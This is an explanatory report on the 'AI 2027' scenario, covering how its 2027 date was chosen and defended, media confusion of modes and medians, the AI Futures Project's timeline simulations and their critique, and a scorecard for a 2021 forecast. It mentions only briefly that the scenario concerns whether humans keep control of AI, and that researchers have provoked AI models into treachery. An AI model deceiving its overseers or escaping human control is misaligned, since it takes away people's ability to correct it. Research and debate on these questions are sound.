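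Observers thought much more about obstacles and past performance than the people doing the work did, but they overcorrected, so their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people they were judging, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An outsider who distrusts an AI company's forecast may likewise be right that it is too early but replace it with a date that is just as far off.

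Newby-Clark and colleagues also tested how readers respond to a scenario. They gave each of 98 students one of the stories about tax returns and asked when the writer had actually sent in the return. The students also saw the writer's instructions, so they knew that the researchers had told the writer to describe an early or a late finish. The researchers had chosen between the two at random, so whether a story described an early or a late finish was no evidence of when its writer would finish.

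The stories still affected the readers' predictions. Those who read an early-finish story predicted on average that the writer had finished 22 days before the deadline, while those who read a late-finish story predicted 6 days before it. Where the researchers could check the real dates, the first group's predictions were about nine days too early and the second group's about seven days too late. The readers took seriously the pessimistic stories that the writers themselves had largely ignored.

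Readers of "AI 2027" have a better reason than these students to move their forecasts toward the date in the story, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't choose the year at random. But readers can't easily tell how much of any change in their forecasts came from the authors' evidence and how much came from imagining 2027 in detail.

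## AI 2027: how its year was chosen, defended and misread

Kokotajlo and his co-authors settled on 2027 before they wrote the published version of the scenario. By the time they published it, their median forecasts were later than 2027. In January 2026 several newspapers reported a delay in their forecasts, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

### How the story got its year

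Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. They had AGI arrive in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to make progress over many steps, notice its mistakes and try something else when it gets stuck. Companies had done little training aimed at this, and he thought a few more tenfold increases might be enough. He also thought that, if the trend continued, AI would max out every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027. That is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody had written hard enough tests.

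His median had been 2027 since December 2022. The dates below come from a record of his past statements that AI Futures Project compiled.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
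| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The first two medians are guesses based on the chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. In November 2020 he was predicting a "point of no return", which need not come at the same time as AGI, so the twenty-year drop during 2020 may be partly due to the change in what he was predicting.

Lifland started with much longer timelines. His median was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people working on AI safety leaned toward early dates. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after AI did far better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. It was 2038 when the project began and 2035 by mid-2024. He doesn't remember exactly why he made the last change, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

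Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were eight years apart in mid-2024, but working on the story's forecasts narrowed the gap to three years by publication. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing an argument that became one of the project's timelines models. Kokotajlo found it persuasive and moved his median from 2027 to 2028. Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, so he moved his median to 2032 and then to 2031.

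Kokotajlo's median moved in February 2025, two months before publication, when the team was already editing a full draft it had finished in December 2024. They considered setting the story about a year later. Lifland told AXRP that they could easily adjust the figures for computing power after writing the text, but that moving AGI to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. For example, a committee in the story decides in the autumn of 2027 whether to slow down, and delaying that decision by a year would have put it just before a presidential election.

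Kokotajlo later explained that a rewrite would have taken a lot of time without really changing the story's implications. He said they would have done it if their modeling had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. Scott Alexander gave the same two reasons more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten, writing that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that "it would be annoying to change".

The year followed Kokotajlo's view because the story was meant to represent what he thought. Lifland said giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He later added that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between their two medians, but hadn't really considered it because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project.

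When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo gave about a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027. Alexander, whose median was later, told readers to treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw roughly a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. Lifland later described it the same way. Jurkovic apparently thought it close to his most likely course of events too, though a reply under the MIRI essay that seems to be his put his median in the second half of 2028.

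These descriptions can both be true, because in a forecast with a long tail, like the earlier lognormal examples, the most likely year can also be a fast case.

### How far the story was a forward forecast

On their website, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped it all and did it again. They say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending", but they had already chosen the year in which AGI would arrive.

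The team could have written the scenario from start to finish without knowing its ending and still have known that AGI would arrive in 2027, if "ending" means what happens to people, such as whether humans keep control. But a reader who sees only the description of the method could easily think that the date also came out of the writing, which it mostly didn't.

In February 2025, Kokotajlo concluded that progress would be slower than he had thought, but the story's date stayed the same. If the date had come purely from writing the story forward, it should have moved later. This is the best evidence that he and his colleagues were treating 2027 as an assumption, which they would give up only if it became implausible.

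The group's research shaped other parts of the story to different degrees. The team first forecast computing power in early 2024, and put the results of that forecast and its later versions straight into the text. To choose the AI's goals, they listed several possibilities and picked the one they thought most likely. Their security research confirmed that China would probably succeed in stealing the AI, and informed some of the details. Their takeoff modeling helped them choose the milestones, but they can't remember whether it also changed the time between them.

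The timelines model on the website served mainly as a check. One LessWrong commenter compared it to a rough calculation that a blogger does mid-post to make sure an idea isn't completely crazy. Kokotajlo replied that this was somewhat accurate but undersold the modeling. He and Lifland were reconstructing events from memory, but they also had dated public statements on the main point. Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median in January 2025, and he gave 2028 in February.

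The early chapters are closest to an ordinary forecast. According to a note before the 2027 chapters in the copy Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors based 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research in the story, so they had to guess how much this would change the trends.

During 2027 the story's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything. In the same note, the authors called that pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If the change takes one year from January 2027, going five times faster would finish it in mid-March 2027, less than ten months sooner, and going five times slower would finish it at the end of 2031, four years later.

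The story therefore combines a most likely year with a median pace, and the two may not fit together. Lifland told AXRP that he expects a fast takeoff if full automation of coding comes early, because an early date would suggest that AI needs less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people thought. By that reasoning, a story with automated coding in early 2027 should have a faster takeoff than the authors' overall median, unless they had already allowed for the early date when they guessed the pace.

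The chapters about 2027 are easiest to defend as an answer to the question of what 2027 will look like if AGI arrives that year. AI 2027 could answer this by working forward in time. Whether AGI actually arrives in 2027 or in 2032 does not determine whether the answer is good.

### The dispute over using the mode

In one forum discussion, a reader found it somewhat disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year. The reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2031, and asked why they hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030. Like Toby Ord, the reader also worried that people would dismiss the authors and the rest of their argument if 2027 passed without AGI.

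Other critics had the same worry. One thought people might dismiss AI safety in 2028, as they dismissed the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. A longtime writer on AI safety thought the title would attract attention in the short term but damage credibility in 2027, and that this would hurt more cooperative people.

Lifland replied that using the mode seemed fine to him if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it. By that standard 2027 was acceptable, since the end of the year was at about the 40th percentile for Kokotajlo and, if the 80th-percentile description is right, about the 20th for Lifland and Alexander.

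But the standard is easy to meet. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his 20th percentile for an automated coder at roughly the end of 2027 and his 75th in the late 2030s, or maybe 2040. He could set a story about automated coding in almost any year of that period and pass his own test. The test rules out extreme dates but gives no reason to prefer 2027 to 2031, so the second half of his condition, being open about the choice, matters more than the first.

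The authors disclosed in the website's first footnote that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Alexander discussed the difference in his announcement, and Kokotajlo mentioned it to the journalist Kevin Roose and told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that his current guess was more like 2028. But many more people saw the title than followed the project closely enough to learn this, and the authors didn't put an explanation in the main text of the front page until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication.

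The graph they circulated added to the misreading because it showed the output of one of their models, which gave somewhat earlier dates than Lifland's all-things-considered forecast. He said they hadn't had time to make a similar graph of their actual views, and that this was perhaps a mistake.

Another reader defended the early date by comparing it to a work plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months might write a four-month plan when asked to list the steps, because the other two months are for delays they can't identify yet. The six-month estimate is better for scheduling other work around the project, but the four-month plan is more useful to a colleague who wants to follow the planner's thinking or suggest improvements. The critic answered that in this case 2028 to 2031 would be "as expected", while 2027 would be what happens if there are no roadblocks.

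The comparison explains why a detailed story often runs smoothly, but AI 2027 took its date from Kokotajlo's overall forecast instead of adding up the steps. He gave 2027 about a 40% chance, far more than the 5% for the date reached by adding the likeliest durations in the four-stage example.

A third defense was that people should hear about a serious danger even if it probably won't come so soon. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and that hardly anyone is preparing for it, has a good reason to describe that future in detail. I think many forecasters would agree that this is the best argument for an early story, but it has little to do with the mode, since it would apply equally to a year that nobody considered the most likely.

 

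Critics suspected that the authors had chosen an early date to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he believed the timeline was that short, and 2027 had been his median for more than a year before the project began, which supports his answer. The decision in early 2025 to keep 2027 is less clear-cut. Lifland said he probably gave some weight to showing that things could get crazy very soon, but didn't know whether this had affected his decision. He also said the authors hadn't explicitly considered how well the date would spread.

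An early warning can also mislead readers who don't think in probabilities. One commenter argued that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as if it either won't happen or certainly will. A vivid story might then move them from ignoring the danger to expecting it in a particular year. Lifland told AXRP that the title led people to focus on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction, toward believing AGI could come quickly.

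The team chose the title with the help of an internal survey. Kokotajlo's favorite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story, and his third choice was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight he thought only the third choice would have been better than "AI 2027", though its proposed web address also included the year. Another commenter doubted that the title mattered much, arguing that nobody would hold it against the authors if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved them if it wasn't.

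Lifland eventually conceded part of the criticism, writing that the team probably should have made their uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story later. They had expected far fewer readers, so they had put more effort into attracting an audience than into anticipating what a very large audience might misunderstand. The critic didn't think more disclaimers would have helped, because the footnotes, graphs and exact dates made the work look more certain than the team was. Alexander called it a fast scenario in a blog post, but that description would probably have helped more in the title.

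### What the newspapers compared

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new computer model of AI progress, and newspapers soon reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted dates. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that this moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

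In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and listed errors by the Washington Post. The project complained, among other things, that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. This seems a little harsh on the Guardian. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's article, said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

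The more serious error was comparing that most likely year with a different kind of number. All the publications except Inc compared it with the new model's date with "median parameters", which comes from running the model once with every uncertain input set to its median. This date can differ from the median of the whole forecast, just as the sum of several stages' medians can differ from the median of their total. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter.

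The same four publications attributed the model's default prediction to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. Lifland's own all-things-considered medians also differed from the model's dates by about a year and a half, later for an automated coder and earlier for TED-AI.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts for AGI show roughly how much difference it makes to switch between the most likely year and the median. The AI Futures Project counts a forecast that names only a year as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's most likely year in April 2025 becomes 2027.5 and his median 2028.5. His median in January 2026 was 2030.95. The most likely years in January 2026 were 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2028 for Lifland, according to a table in the correction that a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog.

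| Change from April 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Old most likely year to new median | 3.45 years | 7.5 years |
| Old median to new median | 2.45 years | 3.5 years |
| Old most likely year to new most likely year | 2 years | 1 year |

For Kokotajlo, switching from the mode to the median accounts for one year of the apparent 3.45-year delay, or 29%. It could account for as little as half a year or as much as a year and a half, depending on whether his old median fell at the very start or the very end of 2028. For Lifland, the switch accounts for four of the 7.5 years, or 53%, assuming that 2027 was his own most likely year as well as the team's.

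The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their forecasts later, and most of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast was real. His probability of AGI by the end of 2027, which doesn't depend on choosing between mode and median, also fell, from about 40% at publication to about 20% in the figures Lifland gave AXRP.

In January 2026, Lifland's median year was four years later than Kokotajlo's, but his most likely year was one year earlier than Kokotajlo's, probably because his forecast was much more spread out.

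The authors accepted some of the blame, acknowledging that the comparison was tricky because they hadn't reported their old medians or new modes very prominently. They also changed the model's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's correction, one author said they had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article had any mistakes.

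The correction also confused some readers. One asked how a superhuman coder could arrive after AGI, since the table gave 2029 and 2028 for AGI but 2030 and 2033 for the coder. The numbers were correct, but the milestones appeared to be in the wrong order because the table listed the most likely years for AGI in a row next to the median years for the coder.

Subtracting one median date from another can give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Lifland's median was about 2032 for an automated coder and about 2035 for TED-AI, but he told AXRP that his median for the interval between them was only about 1.25 years. The three-year gap is longer because the total wait for TED-AI is the sum of two waits with long tails.

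The reported delay was soon out of date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters were reconsidering their timelines again in November.

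## Simulation models: what the timeline models computed

Some of the January 2026 confusion over modes and medians arose because the AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on computer simulations that produce thousands of possible arrival dates. The forecasters enter a range for each uncertain input, and the program calculates each date from values drawn at random from those ranges, as in the earlier house-building example. Someone then has to summarize the dates in one number, such as the mode or the median.

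*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside "AI 2027", contains two such simulations. Both forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive, which happens in March 2027 in the story. An AI qualifies if a company can run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer on 5% of the company's computing power, and if each copy does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

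### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model, called time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 15 minutes with an 80% success rate in early 2025. The forecasters estimated how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how quickly AI would reach it.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed most about the required task length. Jurkovic's middle estimate was 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland set his so high because METR's tasks are easier to check than real work, and because the people whose times METR recorded weren't top experts and didn't know the code beforehand. An AI might therefore match them on very long test tasks and still be unable to replace a company's engineers.

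METR had found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. Both forecasters used a middle estimate of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (a kind of superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each doubling would take longer than the one before.

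If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took, *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) months. With *T* at 4.5 and *r* at 0.9, the total is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The program then shortens the wait because AI speeds up research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI would speed up only the algorithms. In Lifland's middle case the speedup rises from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. His other middle values give roughly these results:

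| Step | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes to 10 working years | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Time needed at the 2024 pace of progress | 73 months | 37 months |
| After adding 4 months to make the AI cheap and fast | 77 months | 41 months |
| Calendar time once AI speeds up research | 40 months | 21 months |
| After subtracting 1.2 months because companies have better models than they release | 39 months | 20 months |
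| Arrival, counting from April 2025 | Mid-2028 | End of 2026 |

The choice of curve alone moves the date by about a year and a half. Even in the "exponential" column, growth is faster than exponential in calendar time, because AI shortens the later doublings.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other model, benchmarks-and-gaps. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters thought this was roughly what the best human could average with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and got a date in 2026. For the simulation, they chose wider date ranges by judgment, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

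The model then adds up the time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle between that score and a superhuman coder. The table gives middle estimates of these times, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, from Lifland and from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
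| Work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| The specialized work of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this cheaply and fast | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Adding medians usually gives too early a total when each step has a long tail, as in the earlier four-stage example. The program avoids this error by drawing a random length for every gap and adding up the draws. It also correlates the draws at 0.7, so a run with one long gap tends to have others.

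Lifland's simulated dates had these medians and modes. He revised both models in May 2025, mainly to account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out.

| Model | Median | Modal year |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2026 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | February 2029 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

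Jurkovic's median was 2027 in both April models. FutureSearch's was 2032 in benchmarks-and-gaps, so people using the same program disagreed by about five years. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a LessWrong post on FutureSearch's forecast, says that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting with a model. Lifland evidently agreed, since his all-things-considered median was 2030, later than the median from either of his April models.

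The May changes moved the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median 15 months later but hardly moved its most likely year.

### Why one model gives three dates

A forecaster can report the most common date among the simulated runs, the date by which half of them have finished, or the date from a single run with every input set to its median. Most of the newspapers used the single-run date in January 2026.

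Suppose a project has two stages. The first is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 5 years, and the second, independently, 1, 2 or 8 years. There are nine equally likely totals:

| | Second stage takes 1 year | 2 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage takes 1 year | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 years | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The most common total is 3 years. With both stages at their median of 2 years, the single run gives 4 years, but only four of the nine totals are 4 years or less, and the median total is 6. The single run leaves out the cases where either stage takes much longer than its median, and a delay of several years in one stage is far more than the other can make up by finishing early.

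The single run can also give a later date than the simulated median. Suppose the time horizon's doubling time is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 months, and the number of doublings needed is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 18. The median inputs give 4 × 10 = 40 months, but the median of the nine possible products is 36. Time-horizon extension mostly multiplies its inputs in this way, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the single run and the simulated median were close for each growth curve.

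Choosing the curve is harder, because there is no middle value between "exponential" and "superexponential". In the worked example, Lifland's middle values put the superhuman coder at the end of 2026 on the superexponential curve and in mid-2028 on the exponential one. His full simulation mixed the two curves and had a median of August 2027, between those dates.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long examination of the code. titotal objected most to the superexponential curve. On that curve, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 45 because 0.9ⁿ never falls below zero. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029, even without any speedup from AI. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number.

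The starting horizon therefore has little effect on the most likely date. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which add 13 years on the exponential curve at the 2024 pace but only eight months on the superexponential curve. The most likely date barely moved because it comes from the fast runs.

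The curve is also very steep near the end. With the middle values, AI would take about five weeks to go from tasks that take 1,000 working years to tasks that take 10,000. titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since neither computing power nor training data would change much in that time, and the program already counts AI's help with research separately.

Another problem was that the program, when run backward in time, implied that algorithms had improved in 2022 at only 0.6 times the 2024 pace. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by just 3% to 30%, so removing the tools couldn't slow it that much.

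titotal found that the fitted RE-Bench curve never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own ranges. When titotal refitted the curve without choosing a ceiling in advance, it had almost levelled off already, well short of 1.5. Lifland had good reason to reject that result, because people had already scored higher, but the data clearly couldn't determine the date without his guess about the ceiling.

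The widely shared graph from "AI 2027" was a separate mistake, because its curve didn't come from either simulation. The curve rose steeply through METR's measurements, and Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo compared new AI models with it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%, and the curve didn't follow the 15% rule.

To show that the measurements are compatible with very different forecasts, titotal drew six curves through them, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points, but endorsed none of the curves. Under Lifland's requirement of 10 working years, the superhuman coder arrives in mid-2026, at the end of 2026, in mid-2029, in mid-2031 and in 2035 on five of the curves, and never on the sixth.

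### What the authors corrected and what they defended

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a full reply that December. The backward run had exposed a real bug. Lifland had meant only the extra speed from AI, the speedup minus 1, to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. The program instead grew the whole speedup that way, from 1.1 to 8.5, so halfway to the superhuman coder it used a speedup of 3.06 instead of 1.87. In the worked example, 77 months of progress take about 50 months of calendar time with the correct formula, instead of 40. The AI Futures Project found that the correction moved the median nine months later in the full time-horizon simulation.

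This change and the May revision together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project team called the shift substantial but still thought 2027 was plausible.

It also apologized for the graph. Lifland had meant to plot a real run but ran out of time, so the team drew a simplified curve and set it to reach the superhuman coder at roughly the right date for the story. A coding error then bent the curve the wrong way. The mistake didn't make the new AI models look better than they should have, because the simplified curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the simulation, so a model that landed on the curve was ahead of the simulation. Still, readers who took the close fit as evidence for 2027 were looking at a curve the team had drawn to fit that date.

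The project defended the superexponential curve and said it should have assigned the curve a probability above 45%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that does better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The project also argued that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so learning to do two-year tasks should be a small step for an AI that can already do one-year tasks.

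This is a good argument that the trend will bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend starts at 15 minutes or that every doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how much easier doublings get, without first checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last for horizons between hours and weeks, and about 30% less for horizons between weeks and years. He concluded that his formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but found no better formula that was equally simple.

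The project argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable AI is further back on the same curve. By that rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 160 years instead of eight months. The argument is consistent, but it means that users can't safely change one of these inputs without the other, which the published code allowed.

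*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, praised the substance of titotal's work but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection seems fair for the oldest measurements, which come from AI that could only do tasks lasting seconds. It is a weaker defence of the speedup formula, whose results contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

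### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both simulations at the end of December 2025. The new AI Futures Model forecasts the Automated Coder (AC) and later milestones up to superintelligence. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI with the methods available on a fixed date, so better algorithms raise it even if a company buys no new chips.

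Automated research feeds back into progress in a loop:

1. More effective compute produces AI that is better at coding and has better research taste.
2. Better coding lets the company carry out experiments faster, until it runs short of computing power to run them on.
3. Better taste lets it learn more from each experiment.
4. The extra research improves the algorithms, but each further improvement takes more research than the last.
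5. Better algorithms and new chips raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the balance between the third and fourth steps. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes 50% more research than the one before. If the smarter AI makes the company 60% more productive each time, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last. If the gain is only 40%, each doubling takes about 7% longer. This balance is why takeoff lasts only months in some of the group's runs and stalls in others.

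In the old models, users chose how much faster research would be at the end, and the program drew a smooth path to that number. The new model calculates the speedup from coding, research taste and computing power, and it gives much smaller speedups before coding is fully automated. According to AI Futures Project, this was the main reason the median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The real change was probably slightly larger, because the new model's milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), is somewhat easier to reach than the old models' superhuman coder.

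Lifland set his own median for AC later than the simulated one, partly in case the program had undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he predicted the superhuman coder for 2030 although his preferred model predicted December 2028. He now thought the later date had been the better forecast. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly relied on the model.

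The group said that rebuilding the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The ranges in the April 2025 models covered uncertainty about the inputs but couldn't cover the possibility that the equations were wrong, and changing the equations shifted the forecast by several years.

### The updates of 2026

The next revision, in April 2026, made the forecasts earlier, this time mostly because of new measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues brought Kokotajlo's median for AC forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and the newest AI models had kept up with that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, the figure he had used a year earlier.

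Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. He had changed how he interpreted the measurements, so nobody could check the change by measuring the AI again. The group also cited the rapid growth of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release.

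The required horizon had been a weakness from the beginning, because Lifland's original range of one month to 1,200 years covers nearly 14 doublings, or more than five years of progress at 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute AC needs. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster a company's engineers work because of AI.

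A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were that uplift was 2, that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubled every five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Date of AC |
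|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The requirement for AC now matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The largest uncertainty is how much AI helps today, which people can study. Estimates still varied widely in August. A METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average that April.

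Anthropic's surveys had shown uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed was doubling every two months. Kokotajlo raised this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. He then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The estimated doubling time is too short if employees have been exaggerating more over time, though exaggeration by a constant proportion would not affect it.

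The full forecasts combined all three methods, with weights that each author chose:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The agreement makes it less likely that the dates resulted from a strange feature of METR's tasks. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the rest of the program is shared.

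### Whether the models tested the story

The story's year can't have come from the April 2025 simulations, because the first draft already used 2027 about a year before METR published the trend that the models extend. The AI Futures Project says it wanted to show readers why 2027 was plausible.

A model written afterward could still have tested the year if some realistic result would have ruled it out, but the ranges were so wide that such a result was unlikely. After corrections that moved the median by more than two years, the time-horizon model still gave about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland told titotal that even someone who was sure the trend wouldn't bend upward by itself would get more than 10% if they accepted his other assumptions. Either probability is high enough for a story that only needs a plausible year.

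The simulations were a better test of the authors' medians than of the story's year. They contributed to Kokotajlo's move to 2028, and the AI Futures Model later moved his median further in a direction he found unintuitive, so he and his colleagues were not just choosing inputs to get the dates they already believed. But Kokotajlo had chosen the story's year on other grounds, and the April models mostly served to explain that choice.

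The 2026 versions are easier to prove wrong because they depend more on quantities that people can measure before AC arrives. If Kokotajlo's August estimates are right, AI should make engineers at the leading companies about three times as fast by January 2027 and five times as fast by June.

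## Scoring the scenarios against events

Kokotajlo's 2021 story runs to 2026, and the AGI year in "AI 2027" is close, so people can now check most of the run-up in both stories against events, but not yet the arrival date.

### The record of the 2021 story

In their 2026 interview, Kokotajlo and Collier went through the predictions in "What 2026 looks like". These were the clearest ones.

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened | Result |
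|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue repays training costs of over $100 million | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion | Hit |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions | The fight began in 2022 | Hit, but two years late |
| 2024 | Nobody trains much bigger models | Companies trained some | Miss |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse | Miss |
| 2025 | Progress comes from running models longer, in groups, before they answer | Companies built reasoning models and teams of agents | Hit |
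| 2025 | Agents come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy | They came from training on math, coding and web research | Right result, wrong route |
| 2025 | Safety researchers tempt AI into treachery and argue about the results | This happened often | Hit |
| 2025 | A popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | Neither of them remembered one | Probably a miss |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful | They did | Hit |
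| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | More than a billion do | Too low |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | This costs too much | Miss |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship grow enormously | They grew much less than he feared | Probably a miss |
| 2026 | Political groups split the internet into separate systems | They didn't | Miss |

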